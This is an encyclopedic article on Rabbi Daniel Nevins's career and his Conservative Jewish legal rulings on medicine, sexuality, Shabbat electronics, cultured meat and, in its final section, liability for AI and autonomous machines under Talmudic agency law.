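# Rabbi Daniel Nevins: his career, his legal rulings and his writing on artificial intelligence

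## Education, ordination and career

Daniel (Danny) Nevins, born in 1966, is an American rabbi in Judaism's Conservative movement and the senior rabbi of New North London Synagogue, the movement's largest congregation in Europe. He previously led a synagogue near Detroit, the rabbinical school of the Jewish Theological Seminary (JTS) in New York, and a Jewish day school in New Jersey. His degrees are in history and Jewish studies, and he came to artificial intelligence through his movement's law committee, where he had already written on other technologies. Readers interested in AI will probably know him through *Artificial Intelligence, Moral Machines and Halakhah*, a 2019 ruling on AI and autonomous machines that he wrote for the committee.

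### Conservative Judaism and its law committee

Halakhah is the body of Jewish religious norms. It governs how Jews carry out the mitzvot, the religious commandments, and covers prayer, food, marriage, mourning and business. Orthodox Jews regard it as binding and are slow to change it, while Reform Jews leave much of its observance to the individual. Conservative Judaism, called Masorti outside North America, treats halakhah as both binding and developing through history. English writers usually translate the word as "Jewish law". Nevins calls that an "imperfect translation" in *Jewish Law*, a page on his website. He understands halakhah as "a devotional form of walking with God", with moral and spiritual aims that most legal systems lack.

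Rabbis apply halakhah to new questions through responsa, written answers argued from earlier sources such as the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic debate from late antiquity. In the Conservative movement, the responsa with official standing come from the Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, the law committee of the Rabbinical Assembly, the association of Conservative rabbis. The committee has twenty-five voting rabbis, according to the Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law and Standards*. Five lay representatives of the movement's congregations and one cantor also sit on it, without a vote. A rabbi or an arm of the movement sends in a question, a committee member drafts an answer, and a subcommittee discusses it before the full committee hears it, usually at two meetings. The answer needs six votes in favour to pass. Members may attach concurring or dissenting opinions, but these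 have no official status.

A responsum needs only six of the committee's twenty-five votes, and members may vote for more than one paper, so the committee can approve responsa that contradict each other. It did so in December 2006 on homosexuality. Nevins and two colleagues, Elliot Dorff and Avram Reisner, had written a responsum that opened the way to ordaining gay and lesbian rabbis, and Joel Roth had written one defending the traditional position. JTA's *Conflicting Conservative opinions expected to open the way for gays* reported 13 votes for each, so at least one rabbi voted for both. A third paper, by Leonard Levy, sided with Roth and passed with the minimum six. Two others, which would have removed every barrier, won seven votes each but failed. JTA's *What the Conservative rulings on homosexuality really mean* explained that the committee had classed them as takanot, enactments that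 need an absolute majority. Roth, Levy and two other members resigned in protest at the approval of the paper by Nevins, Dorff and Reisner.

When the committee has issued two opposite official answers, the rules leave the choice to each congregation's rabbi. As the *mara d'atra*, the local authority on religious practice, the rabbi considers the committee's positions and then decides. The exception is a small class of "Standards of Religious Practice", which bind every member of the Rabbinical Assembly, as Stein notes in a study of the ban on officiating at interfaith marriages. The committee can propose such a standard, but the Assembly has to enact it.

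Conservative rabbis have argued about this arrangement for decades. At the Assembly's 1976 convention, some members moved to replace the committee, which dates from 1927, with a panel that would answer individual rabbis and publish nothing authoritative. The motion failed. Gordon Tucker gave the fullest justification of the rules in *A Principled Defense of the Current Structure and Status of the CJLS* (1993). He describes two understandings of majority rule in rabbinic tradition. In the first, which he finds in the medieval commentator Nahmanides, providence guides the majority of a court to the right answer, so dissent after the vote is disobedience. The second starts from a passage in the Palestinian Talmud in which Moses asks God what the law is and God tells him to follow the majority. Tucker takes this to mean that God left religious truth indeterminate, and that debate and voting are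 people's best means of approaching it. On this view, a majority has no special access to truth, and an argument that loses a vote keeps its value.

Tucker defends the practical rules on that basis. The threshold of six votes separates a position with some collective judgment behind it from one rabbi's opinion. Additional votes do not affect a paper's standing, because the committee exists to guide rabbis, not to coerce them. Rabbis owe its rulings "extraordinary weight" in their own deliberations. They may reject every approved position on a question, but they cannot then claim the committee's backing. The 2019 ruling on AI is therefore an official position of Conservative Judaism that no Conservative rabbi is obliged to adopt.

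### From New Jersey to ordination

Nevins himself is the source for what is known about why he became a Conservative rabbi, chiefly through newspaper interviews in 1996, 2007 and 2021. He was recalling events years later and may have made the story neater than it was. But the three accounts agree on the main points, and his dates fit the biographies his employers published.

Nevins grew up in River Vale, New Jersey, in a family that belonged to a Reform temple. His parents decided to hold his bar mitzvah at the Western Wall in Jerusalem on a weekday, when he would have to wear tefillin, the leather boxes that Jews bind on the arm and head for morning prayer. The temple's rabbi thought the practice archaic and refused to teach him, according to *The God Squad*, a 1996 profile in the Detroit Jewish News. The family found an Orthodox teacher, and the refusal made them more curious. They left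 the temple for a Conservative synagogue whose rabbi, Andre Ungar, became Nevins's model. In *Enlarging the tent*, a 2021 profile in the Jewish Standard, he credits Ungar and his wife Judy with showing him a religious life in which women and men were equals. He also got used to public speaking at the synagogue. As the only teenager who came regularly, he handed each bar mitzvah boy a certificate, and his twenty seconds of remarks grew into short sermons.

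Nevins moved from public school to the Frisch School, an Orthodox high school in Paramus, and spent his summers at Ramah, the Conservative movement's camps, a period he has called a "split screen". At Frisch he discovered a talent for Talmud. After graduating in 1984 he studied for a year at Yeshivat HaMivtar, an Orthodox academy in Jerusalem, where he asked each of his rabbis why they lived as they did. One answered that what had been good enough for his father and grandfather was good enough for him. Nevins saw that such answers satisfied the rabbis but would not satisfy him. The academy's founder had also started one for women, where Nevins had friends. He says they were as skilled in Talmud as the men, but unlike him they could not become rabbis.

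Nevins then spent a year at Brandeis University before moving to Harvard, where he studied history and at first prayed with the Orthodox students. He told the Jewish Standard that he felt "bifurcated". Historians ask where an idea comes from and in what context it arose, but in the Judaism he had been learning, everything was timeless and came from Sinai. By his third year he had joined the egalitarian minyan, a prayer group in which women and men take the same roles. He found students there who brought their history, philosophy and science into their Jewish learning.

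In 1996 Nevins said that he could have chosen the Orthodox rabbinate if he had been able to accept its intellectual boundaries and its limits on women's role in ritual. He returned to the role of women in 2007, telling the Jewish Standard (*New rabbinical school dean has local roots*) that he wanted to work where women were "fully included in intellectual study and a leadership capacity". He had also ruled out Reform Judaism because he thought it had become hostile to traditional practices such as keeping kosher.

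Nevins chose between the rabbinate and a doctorate in his last year at Harvard, and he has described the choice in two ways. In the 1996 version, he is in the laundry room at home around Thanksgiving when his father, a physician, asks whether a professor's life would let him spread his wings as a rabbi's might. Nevins concluded that rabbinical school offered five years of graduate study, a lifetime of teaching and a chance to affect the Jewish community. In the 2021 version, he tries to write the one-page statement of purpose for Princeton's doctoral programme and cannot, while the five essays that JTS required "wrote themselves". The two versions are compatible, but the earlier one gives a fuller account of his reasons, since it shows that he wanted both a scholar's work and a public role, which he later found in writing responsa.

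He graduated from Harvard in 1989 and entered JTS that autumn. The seminary gave him a master's degree in 1991 and ordained him in 1994. He held a Wexner Graduate Fellowship, an award for future Jewish leaders, and counted Joel Roth, later his opponent on the law committee, among the teachers who shaped him. It is unclear whether he also has a Harvard master's degree in history. A JTS press release reprinted in Jewschool's *Rabbi Danny Nevins Appointed Dean of JTS Rabbinical School* (2007) lists one, but his own website lists only the bachelor's degree from Harvard.

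Nevins first worked with the law committee as its student secretary, from 1992 to 1994, before he had a congregation of his own.

### Thirteen years in Michigan

Nevins took his first post in 1994, as assistant rabbi at Adat Shalom Synagogue, a congregation of about 1,050 households in the Detroit suburb of Farmington Hills. He spent much of his time teaching, making pastoral visits and working with young people. According to the 1996 profile, he prepared teenagers for a trip to Israel and kept in touch by e-mail and beeper. A 17-year-old in his Talmud class liked that he played the drums and "surfs the Internet".

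The board decided in December 1997 that Nevins would succeed the senior rabbi, Efry Spectre, who had led the synagogue for 21 years. Dorfman reported at the time, in *Decision Maker*, that Nevins took over on October 11, 1999, on a three-year contract, and was formally installed on April 30, 2000. Nevins later dated the promotion to 2000. He told the paper that he was now the rabbi "who determines Jewish practice and Jewish law for the congregation", which is the role of the *mara d'atra*. The same article lists him as a member of the law committee, which votes on rulings for the whole movement, and *About*, the biographical page on his website, dates his membership from 1999.

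Much of his other work in Michigan involved more than one Jewish movement. He helped to found a Jewish high school, now the Frankel Jewish Academy, and at first assumed that it would be Conservative. According to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Why Rabbi Daniel Nevins is leaving JTS for a day school*, he changed his mind after the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 divided the local Jewish community. He decided that a school tied to no denomination could give the community some common ground. He was also president of the Michigan Board of Rabbis for two years, until June 2002. Its members ranged from Orthodox to Humanistic, a movement that practises Judaism without God. Dorfman (2002), in *Examining Priorities*, quotes him on the effort to make "a safe space for discussing substantive issues" among them. In 2005 he led a group of Protestant and Catholic clergy to Rome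 and Israel.

In a letter quoted in Dorfman's *Rabbi Danny Nevins in the Detroit Jewish News*, Nevins told his congregants as he was leaving that he could not imagine being happier as a congregational rabbi. But his mother had died in 2005, and he had begun to think about how far he lived from his family. In 2006 his mentor, William Lebeau, announced that he would retire as dean of the JTS rabbinical school, and Nevins applied for the job. In 2007 he explained the decision as a chance to make "a larger impact on the Jewish world"; he mentioned the role of his mother's death only in the 2021 interview.

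### Dean of the rabbinical school

Nevins was interviewing for the deanship in December 2006, when the committee approved the responsum on homosexuality that he had co-written. He told the Jewish Standard in 2021 that "I was a little worried that it would make me radioactive". He had reason to worry, because JTS had not yet decided whether to admit openly gay students and four of the ruling's opponents had just left the committee. JTS nevertheless announced his appointment on January 29, 2007, less than eight weeks after the vote. In Nevins's view, the seminary seemed to want "someone who was willing to take a stand". No one at JTS said so publicly, but its press release listed the ruling among his writings, and the incoming chancellor, Arnold Eisen, praised his years on the committee. JTS would probably not have publicized the ruling if it had been embarrassed by it. One reader of the Jewschool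 blog complained that the choice was "stacking the deck" in favour of admitting gay students. Another replied that Lebeau, the outgoing dean, had also openly favoured equal ordination but had lacked the power to bring it about.

Nevins took up the post on July 1, 2007, and held it for fourteen years. He also became dean of the seminary's Division of Religious Leadership, which put him in charge of training cantors, and chaired the department that taught professional and pastoral skills. According to *About Rabbi Danny Nevins*, a biography published by the Chicago synagogue Anshe Emet, he supervised the training of about 300 rabbis and 75 cantors, and helped to set up a rabbinical programme in Jerusalem and the seminary's Center for Pastoral Education. These are round figures from a text meant to introduce him favourably, but 300 rabbis in fourteen years, or about 21 a year, is plausible for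 a school of that kind.

His formula for the curriculum was "the head, the heart, and the hands", which he links on his website to engaging with Jewish wisdom, creating compassionate communities and pursuing justice. In *Rabbi Daniel Nevins to Step Down at End of Academic Year*, JTS chancellor Shuly Rubin Schwartz wrote that he had worked to combine all three in the school's courses and programmes, and that his deanship of the rabbinical school would be the longest in fifty years. Her letter is good evidence for the length of his deanship, which anyone at JTS could have checked, but weaker evidence for the quality of the teaching, since farewell letters tend to be warm.

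The deanship also led him to write more. He stayed on the law committee, and he said that at JTS "I started writing a lot of responsa" on subjects that intrigued him. His website lists three principal responsa that he wrote or co-wrote while at Adat Shalom and seven from his years as dean, including the rulings on electricity, genetic engineering, cultured meat and AI. The academic setting probably mattered, because a congregational rabbi decides the questions his congregation brings him, often quickly, while a dean with a library and scholarly colleagues can spend months on a question that few congregants have asked.

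Nevins told eJewishPhilanthropy that, until the coronavirus pandemic, he had expected to stay at JTS for the rest of his career. In a letter to the seminary in autumn 2020, he wrote that the pandemic had reminded him "that community building is essential" and that he planned to serve again "in a local capacity". He named no particular school, and Golda Och Academy, which later hired him, formed its search committee only that November. He considered returning to a synagogue, but his experience of the lockdowns drew him to a school. Remote teaching worked well enough for the adults at JTS but could not match the immersive life of a day school, which he came to see as the place where Jewish identity forms. Even before the pandemic, helping his students apply for jobs each year had made him wonder whether he should "get back out there, too". He left at the end of the academic year, and Jan Uhrbach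 succeeded him as interim dean.

### A day school, then London

Golda Och Academy, in West Orange, New Jersey, teaches children from pre-kindergarten through high school. It belongs to the Conservative tradition but also takes pupils from Reform, Orthodox and unaffiliated families. Nevins became head of school on July 1, 2021, the starting date given in the academy's *GOA Board of Trustees Announces Rabbi Danny Nevins as New Head*. He had taught in schools and helped to found one, but had never run one. He began by holding about 130 individual meetings with teachers and staff over two months. During the hiring process, he had warned the school that he would be "bringing a Jewish agenda" and that college admissions would not be his main concern.

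In January 2024 the trustees renewed his contract for three more years. They said in Golda Och Academy's *Board of Trustees Community Update* (2024) that enrolment had risen under him for the first time in many years, but gave no numbers. By the summer of 2025 Carrie Zucker Siegel, the principal of the lower school, had replaced him as head. The date is inferred from Golda Och Academy's *Message from the Head of School*, in which Siegel announces a finance officer who would start on August 1, 2025. Nevins had been head for about four years, and at least eighteen months of his renewed contract remained. When the school announced Siegel's appointment, it gave no reason for the change and did not mention him. His later biographies list the post without saying why it ended.

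In October 2025, The Jewish Chronicle's *New North London looks overseas for its new senior rabbi* (2025) described Nevins as the volunteer leader of a minyan at Ansche Chesed, a synagogue in New York, and as one of two candidates shortlisted for the London post. The other was Michel Schlesinger, a Brazilian-born rabbi who also worked in New York. The post was held by Jonathan Wittenberg, who had announced his retirement in December 2024 after nearly four decades with the congregation. New North London has more than 3,000 members, according to Jewish News' *New North London recommends American rabbi as successor to Rabbi Jonathan Wittenberg*, and both its recruitment group and its council chose Nevins unanimously. The members then voted, and The Jewish Chronicle (2026) reported on January 8 that 93.5 per cent had approved the appointment and that he would formally start in the summer.

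He took up the post. *Rabbi Danny Nevins*, a profile by Masorti Judaism, the movement's British body, states that he "is now Senior Rabbi" of the synagogue. His reasons are less well documented than those for any earlier move. In his statements to the London papers, he expressed gratitude and admiration for the community, as new rabbis do. But the move fits the wish he expressed in 2020 to serve a local community again, and it returned him to congregational work after nineteen years.

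British Masorti rabbis had relied on Nevins's work long before he arrived. When they ruled on same-sex relationships, they built on his 2006 responsum because they lacked the capacity for "a similarly searching and extensive process" of their own, according to their statement, reproduced on the blog Rabbi on a Narrow Bridge (2015). Nevins kept writing for the American committee between the vote and the move. On May 5, 2026, the committee approved his responsum on a new method of organ donation, with 18 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions.

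## His rulings on dignity, medicine and technology

Nevins was writing about medical ethics before he decided to become a rabbi. According to *Torah and Technology*, a 2024 profile in the Jewish Standard, he interned as a Harvard undergraduate at the "Hastings Institute for Bioethics", presumably the Hastings Center in New York State. There he wrote "Knocking on Heaven's Door", a paper comparing Protestant, Catholic and Jewish views on withholding life support from terminally ill patients. His interviews with rabbis taught him that "in Judaism, ethics and law typically overlap". Acting on an ethical view requires deciding exactly what to do, and Jewish scholars have mostly worked that out in legal writing. He also published an article on the subject in an undergraduate journal, and the theologian Harvey Cox included it in the sourcebook for his popular Harvard course "Jesus and the Moral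 Life".

### Breath and the definition of death

Nevins returned to the subject of life support in 2004, when he was a congregational rabbi in Michigan. *Contemporary Criteria for the Declaration of Death* asks exactly when a person dies according to halakhah. A ventilator can keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain has stopped working. If that patient is dead, surgeons may remove the heart and liver to save other people's lives, but if the patient is still alive, removing them is murder. Nevins had help from his father, a physician, and from five members of his congregation, three of them neurologists and two lung specialists.

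His main source is a Talmudic discussion of a building that collapses on Shabbat. Rescuers must dig for anyone who may be alive, but they must leave a dead body until Shabbat ends. The rabbis disagree about whether rescuers must uncover a motionless victim as far as the nose or the heart to determine whether the person is dead. Rav Papa, a later sage, limits the dispute to victims found feet first. Once rescuers have reached the nose and found no breath, they don't need to check anything else, because Genesis refers to "the breath of life" in the nostrils. The medieval codes adopted the breath test and rejected the heart test.

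A second group of texts treats people and animals with severed necks as dead even while their bodies twitch. Earlier supporters of brain death, including Avram Reisner, had inferred from these texts that the destruction of the brain stem is itself death. Nevins disagreed, because he saw no reason to think the ancient rabbis attached special importance to the nervous system. He argued that the rabbis counted these people and animals as dead because the severed neck left them unable to breathe.

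That reading made the apnea test decisive. In this test, doctors turn off the ventilator for several minutes and measure the rise of carbon dioxide in the blood. They do this only after they have ruled out reversible causes, such as drugs or severe cold, and found no sign of brain function. In Nevins's view, a patient who then makes no effort to breathe is dead by the Talmud's standard. He compared the continuing heartbeat to the twitching of a severed limb. He pointed out that a heart can beat outside the body, and that nobody thinks a heart transplant recipient has died and been reborn. The committee approved the ruling by 12 votes to none, with one abstention.

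Orthodox rabbis are divided on whether brain death counts as death. J. David Bleich, a leading opponent of that view, held that halakhah makes the heartbeat decisive, and cited the nineteenth-century authority Moses Sofer in support. Nevins answered with a passage Bleich had not quoted, in which Sofer rules that rescuers should stop violating Shabbat for a person once breathing has stopped. Nevins has the stronger textual argument, but his medical argument is less secure. A person with a high spinal injury may be unable to breathe unaided and still be conscious, so loss of breath alone cannot establish death. The ruling avoids declaring such a person dead only because it also requires tests of the brain, so it depends on neurology more than Nevins's emphasis on breath suggests.

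He partly acknowledged the problem in updates from 2018 that appear in the revised *Contemporary Criteria for the Declaration of Death* (2021). Doctors had declared a girl named Jahi McMath brain-dead in 2013, but she lived on a ventilator until 2018 and went through puberty. The neurologist Alan Shewmon examined her and concluded that she had been minimally conscious and that doctors cannot currently verify brain death. Nevins called this position an outlier and kept his conclusions, but he told rabbis to ask doctors about conditions that mimic brain death before permitting a transplant.

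The same concern led him to forbid a form of organ donation in *Human Organ Procurement with NRP* (2026). In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), doctors withdraw life support, wait for the heart to stop, typically wait five minutes more and declare death. A machine then pumps oxygenated blood through part of the body to keep the organs healthy. In the more common version, which a 2024 survey cited by Nevins put at 69 per cent of American procedures, the heart is expected to start beating again, and surgeons block the arteries to the brain so that the donor cannot regain consciousness. Nevins objects that the doctors declared death because circulation had stopped, but the procedure restarts it. Nobody has tested the donor for brain death, so blocking the arteries may itself kill the donor. Defenders reply that circulation did stop, the team observed the waiting period and the donor wanted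 to donate. Nevins permitted the other version, which supplies blood only to the abdominal organs and does not restart the heart.

In 2004 Nevins argued that a heartbeat does not show that a patient is alive, but in 2026 he ruled that the return of a heartbeat was enough to undo a declaration of death. The two rulings can be reconciled because in 2010 the committee, with his vote, accepted the end of circulation as a separate ground for declaring death. In 2026 he held that whichever ground the doctors use has to remain true until they remove the organs. Reisner was among the five members who abstained.

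At the end of March 2020, while recovering from a mild case of Covid-19, Nevins also wrote about rationing treatment. Elliot Dorff took a different approach in a separate responsum. The two agreed on a shared statement of findings, and the committee approved both papers that May.

### Human dignity

Nevins's website lists a short opinion from May 2000, his first year on the committee, about the *mamzer*, a child of adultery or incest whom the Torah bars from marrying most other Jews. He wanted to keep the category formally but aggressively use traditional ways of disallowing the evidence that would place a child in it. He later used the same method several times, leaving the biblical rule in place while reducing the harm it does.

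His first full responsum, approved in January 2003, was on blind Jews and the public reading of the Torah. The reader has to read from the scroll itself, so a blind person who chants from Braille does not fulfil the obligation for the congregation. Nevins upheld that rule but, according to the wiki entry *Daniel S. Nevins*, ruled that blind people may lead prayers, be called up to the Torah and chant the reading from the Prophets. He also suggested that a future device might let them meet the requirement by reading directly from the scroll.

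The 2006 responsum on homosexuality applied this method to a much larger dispute. Since 1992 the committee's policy had kept openly gay and lesbian Jews out of the movement's rabbinical schools. Nevins found that two colleagues had reached conclusions similar to his. Dorff had studied the social science on sexual orientation, and Reisner had studied the Talmudic texts in depth. In My Jewish Learning's *Conservative Halakhah and Homosexuality*, Nevins describes his "main insight" as the use of human dignity. The Talmud teaches that human dignity is great enough to override a prohibition in the Torah. In practice rabbis apply the principle only to rabbinic prohibitions, and the argument in *Homosexuality, Human Dignity & Halakhah* (2006) depends on that limit.

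*Summary of "Homosexuality, Human Dignity and Halakha"* (2006), which Nevins wrote with two co-authors, begins with the psychological claim that sexual orientation is integral to a person and that gay people cannot simply "convert". It then reads the biblical ban narrowly, as covering only anal sex between men, and classes all other prohibitions on same-sex intimacy as rabbinic. Obeying those rabbinic prohibitions would mean lifelong celibacy for gay and lesbian Jews. The paper holds that this humiliates them, and that human dignity therefore sets aside the rabbinic prohibitions but not the biblical one.

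The committee approved the responsum by Nevins and his colleagues by 13 votes to 12. It also approved two opposing papers, Roth's *Homosexuality Revisited* (2006) and Levy's *Same-Sex Attraction and Halakhah* (2006). The published lists of voters show that two members made this possible by each voting for the responsum and one opposing paper. Adam Kligfeld supported Roth's paper, and Aaron Mackler supported Levy's, which eight members opposed and which would have failed without his vote. Roth, Levy, Mayer Rabinowitz and Joseph Prouser resigned. According to Nevins, all four acted on principle and not in anger, and the whole committee prayed and had lunch together afterwards.

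Criticism came from both sides. Frydman-Kohl (2007), in *You have wrestled with God and human and prevailed*, dissented in support of Roth and Levy, though he began with the inner conflict of an Orthodox rabbi who was secretly gay. A blog post, *Homosexuality in halacha V* (2007), identified the weakest step in the ruling. It accepted for the sake of argument that most of the prohibitions are rabbinic, but insisted that "dignity" is a legal term here, with a narrower meaning than its ordinary one. One can therefore deny that the principle covers this case without denying that gay people deserve respect. The objection is serious because one of the Talmud's examples of dignity only permits a person to carry stones for use in a latrine on Shabbat, and setting aside a whole class of prohibitions for a person's lifetime is a much larger use of the same idea.

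More liberal members thought the ruling did too little, since it left gay men under a ban that no heterosexual couple faces in the same way. Gordon Tucker, Myron Geller and Robert Fine, who had signed the papers that would have removed every barrier, also voted for the compromise.

In 2007 Nevins explained to the Jewish Standard why the ruling relied on human dignity. He said he had been looking for "Jewish vocabulary", and that human dignity was integral to Jewish law, not an outside concern. The ruling opened the way for openly gay and lesbian students at JTS and at the Ziegler School in Los Angeles, and eventually at the Schechter seminary in Jerusalem. In May 2012 the committee approved another paper by the same three authors, which provided ceremonies and documents for same-sex marriage and divorce.

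### Electricity on Shabbat

On the same day in 2012, the committee voted on Nevins's first responsum about everyday technology. Many people were by then reading books and newspapers on tablets, and JTA's *Can Electronics Ever Mix With Shabbat?* (2012) was about whether Jews could do so on Shabbat, when they are supposed to unplug. The Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic code, lists thirty-nine kinds of labour forbidden on Shabbat. The Forward reported that rabbis had for decades banned electricity because they classed it as fire.

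In *The Use of Electrical and Electronic Devices on Shabbat* (2012), Nevins concluded that using electricity is not in itself forbidden labour, so each device has to be judged by its function. A microwave oven cooks, and cooking is one of the thirty-nine forbidden labours. Composing messages on a computer is writing, another of these labours. He also considered health, dignity, conservation and the spiritual joy of Shabbat. The committee approved the responsum by 17 votes to 2, with two abstentions.

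Both opponents wrote dissents. Reisner, Nevins's co-author in 2006, called the account of labour "exciting" in *A Dissent Justified* (2012) but could not accept the ruling. Elie Kaplan Spitz wanted more leniency. His *On the Limited Use of Electronics on Shabbat* (2012) proposed letting people warm cooked food in a microwave and use electronic devices to read and converse. The committee discussed his paper for several hours that October. According to Spitz, members based their replies mostly on their own practice and stressed the need to keep Shabbat distinct from the working week. Marc Gary, a lawyer who represented the movement's congregations, disagreed with them.

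Nevins had given a similar answer to The Forward, saying that people felt "a little bit spooked out by their technology" and sensed that the boundary between machine and person was blurring. He thought that Shabbat should feel different. This only partly answers Spitz, because it explains why a rabbi might restrict devices but not why reading on a screen should count as labour when reading a book does not. But it shows that by 2012 Nevins was thinking about how machines affect their users, as well as about which acts the law forbids.

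### Genes, cultured meat and pig organs

Nevins's next two responsa on technology were about biology. In 2015 he asked whether genetic engineering breaks the Torah's ban on *kilayim*, the mixing of species. He concluded that the ban does not restrict most genetic modification but does forbid creating an organism of two species, especially if one is human. The committee approved the paper by 21 votes to none.

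*The Kashrut of Cultured Meat* (2017) addresses whether meat grown from cells in a laboratory can be kosher. Mark Post, a Dutch researcher who had presented the first such hamburger in 2013, answered Nevins's technical questions and reviewed a draft. Nevins first decided that cells, like eggs and milk, are kosher only if they come from a kosher animal. Meat grown from pig cells therefore counts as pork, however many times the cells divide.

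The harder problem was the ban on eating flesh taken from a living animal, since technicians collect the cells by biopsy from a live cow. Zvi Ryzman, an Orthodox writer, had tried to avoid this problem by comparing the cells to a human embryo in its first forty days, which the Talmud calls mere water. Nevins rejected the comparison because the cow is fully alive and the cells are adult ones. He argued instead that nobody eats the original cells, because they multiply by the trillions over weeks or months and the chance that one of them ends up in a given portion is tiny. The descendant cells were never part of an animal. They also need a growth medium, which Nevins required to be free of animal products, although at the time it commonly contained serum from the blood of calf fetuses.

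He then had to decide whether the product is meat or *pareve*, a neutral food that Jews may eat with either meat or dairy. Gelatin was a possible precedent because some authorities treat it as neutral even when it comes from animals. But gelatin, unlike muscle cells, passes through an inedible stage during manufacture. Ryzman had also cited legends of rabbis who created a calf by mystical means, and a commentator's suggestion that Abraham could serve such meat with milk. Nevins found these sources entertaining but would not base a practical rule on them.

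In his responsum on cultured meat, Nevins grants that a case for calling it pareve exists, but rules that it is "meaty according to the rabbis", the status of chicken. The Jewish Standard profile gives only the first half of this argument, reporting that he considers cultured meat pareve. He gives three reasons for the ruling: doubts about biblical law call for strictness, the traditional separation of meat and milk should be preserved, and two identical-looking products under different rules would confuse people. "There will be no kosher cheeseburger", he writes. Because the meat status is rabbinic, some restrictions might not apply, such as the custom of avoiding meat in the days before the summer fast of the Ninth of Av.

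The committee approved the ruling by 21 votes to 1. *The Kashrut of Cultured Chicken* (Brody and Aaronson, 2026) later adopted his reasoning about the source cells and the growth medium and reached the same result for poultry. That paper passed by 20 votes to none.

Nevins also worked on genetics outside the committee, as a member of an ethics group on animal-to-human transplants at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. Scientists alter the genes of pigs so that human immune systems are less likely to reject their organs. Some of this work involves putting human DNA into pigs, which comes close to the mixing he had forbidden in 2015. He told the Jewish Standard that he would generally permit it, presumably because a pig with a few altered genes is still a pig. When a colleague worried about the animals, he answered that nobody needs to eat pork to survive, but someone might need a pig's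 kidney. He saw no reason to forbid raising pigs for organs if the law lets farmers raise them for food. In 2026 he was more reserved, describing these transplants as still experimental and noting concerns about animal suffering and cost.

### Precedent, values and consequences

Nevins collected his work on these subjects, including the AI ruling, in *Torah and Technology: Circuits, Cells, and the Sacred Path* (Izzun Books, 2024). In the introduction he explains his theory of halakhah, in which precedents bind but a rabbi has to read them together with the ethical values in the tradition. He also thinks consequences matter, and told the Jewish Standard that it is irresponsible for a jurist to "look only at precedent and never at impact". He grants that Jewish ethics usually rests on rules and duties, but he suspects that the ancient rabbis were "closet consequentialists". He cites their principle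 that a court should not impose a decree that most of the community will not keep.

In a chapter on online prayer, Nevins draws on an eighteenth-century precedent. Some Jewish prayers need a *minyan*, a quorum of ten. Chaim Yosef David Azulai, while quarantined in Italy, was asked whether six men in one building and four in another could form one. A road separated the buildings and a guard kept the men from meeting, but they could just see each other. Azulai counted them as ten, because it would be wrong for forty days to pass without the mourners' prayer. During the pandemic, Nevins reasoned that video calls had changed the means but not the basic facts. He accepted an online minyan, at least on weekdays, if ten people showed their faces and left their microphones on to respond.

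The theory does not specify how much weight a good result should have against a precedent, so a critic could fairly ask what prevents a rabbi from finding the result he wants. Nevins's rulings suggest that consequences guide him where the sources leave room for choice, but that he does not use them to overturn what he regards as a biblical prohibition. In 2006 he set aside rabbinic prohibitions because of the harm of enforced celibacy, but he kept the biblical one in place. In 2017 the risk of confusion made him stricter than some of his precedents required. In 2026 he began by noting that thirteen Americans die each day for lack of a compatible organ, but he still refused to let doctors take one life to save another.

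In *Between the Lines* (2024), JTS presented the book as guidance for Jews who practise halakhah and as reading for anyone with ethical questions about technology. Nevins has had to defend the second aim. When someone at a conference politely asked him why anyone should care what Judaism says about genetic engineering, he replied that a three-thousand-year-old tradition might have useful ideas about new problems. He added that large religious communities may distrust radical inventions, and are more likely to accept them if their leaders have taken part in the discussion.

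## The 2019 ruling on artificial intelligence

The law committee approved the AI ruling on June 19, 2019, by 18 votes to none, with no abstentions. The ruling is titled *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*; the other title comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on Nevins's website. Nevins asks whether Jews are liable under halakhah for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on Shabbat. He also asks whether engineers should build Jewish ethical principles into vehicles, weapons and medical systems, and let those systems decide matters of life and death. His third question is whether a robot could perform a mitzvah, or count as a person, or even as a Jew.

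Four months before the vote, Nevins still did not know who should pay when a self-driving car causes damage. He admitted this in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye. Who is Responsible?* (2019), a February commentary on the weekly Torah portion, in which he described the responsum as a draft. That spring he taught a JTS seminar called "Writing Responsa", and he thanks its students in the final text. He also thanks Sergey Feldman, an AI researcher who drew his attention to bias in machine learning and to efforts to make AI systems' decisions explainable, and Michael Paasche-Orlow, a physician who explained the use of virtual assistants in health care.

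Nevins had little earlier rabbinic work to build on. He calls rabbis' engagement with machine ethics up to then "negligible" and thinks the stakes are too high for such neglect, but he does not explain it. Nadav Berman, who had shown him an unpublished article on autonomous weapons, offers two reasons in the published version, *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). He observes that Israeli rabbis who write about the army mostly help individual religious soldiers keep Shabbat and the dietary laws, and pay much less attention to how the army fights. He also blames formalism, the treatment of halakhah as a set of fixed rules, because it makes the law hard to apply to new situations.

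### Agents, courtyards and chickens

Jewish law lets people act through agents. A man may betroth a woman through a representative, for example, and the Talmud's general rule is that a person's agent is like the person. But the agent normally has to share the principal's obligations. Rabbi Yannai ruled that a Jewish farmer could not appoint a non-Jew to separate his tithes, because non-Jewish farmers had no duty to tithe.

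The Talmud also has a case about animals. A Jew may walk only a limited distance on Shabbat, but can extend the limit by having food placed at a chosen spot beforehand. If an elephant or a monkey carries the food there, the act is invalid unless the sender watches the animal and another person receives the food. Later rabbis called this kind of carrying "the act of a monkey" and used the idea to let couriers transport bills of divorce. Nevins infers that a person bound by the commandment must begin and complete the act, while an animal or a machine may do the middle part.

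Under a separate rule, no one can appoint an agent for a transgression. If a man sends someone to steal a neighbour's ox, the thief is liable, because he should have obeyed God instead of the sender. The sender is still morally at fault. The rabbis then considered a courtyard, which in their law can acquire ownerless objects for its owner when they land in it. If the object turns out to belong to someone else, the courtyard's owner is liable. Ravina explained that this is because a courtyard has no obligations of its own, while Rav Sama's reason was that it cannot refuse what people put there.

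Nevins applies both reasons to machines. A self-driving car has no duties under the Torah and cannot decline an order that falls within its programming, so liability stays with a person. Whipping the car for "murdering" a pedestrian would make no more sense than punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. Ravina's reason would still apply if machines could refuse orders. Nevins imagines an AI assistant that refuses to take an alcoholic to a liquor store. Such a machine would no longer resemble Rav Sama's courtyard, but it would still have no obligations and no money to pay a fine.

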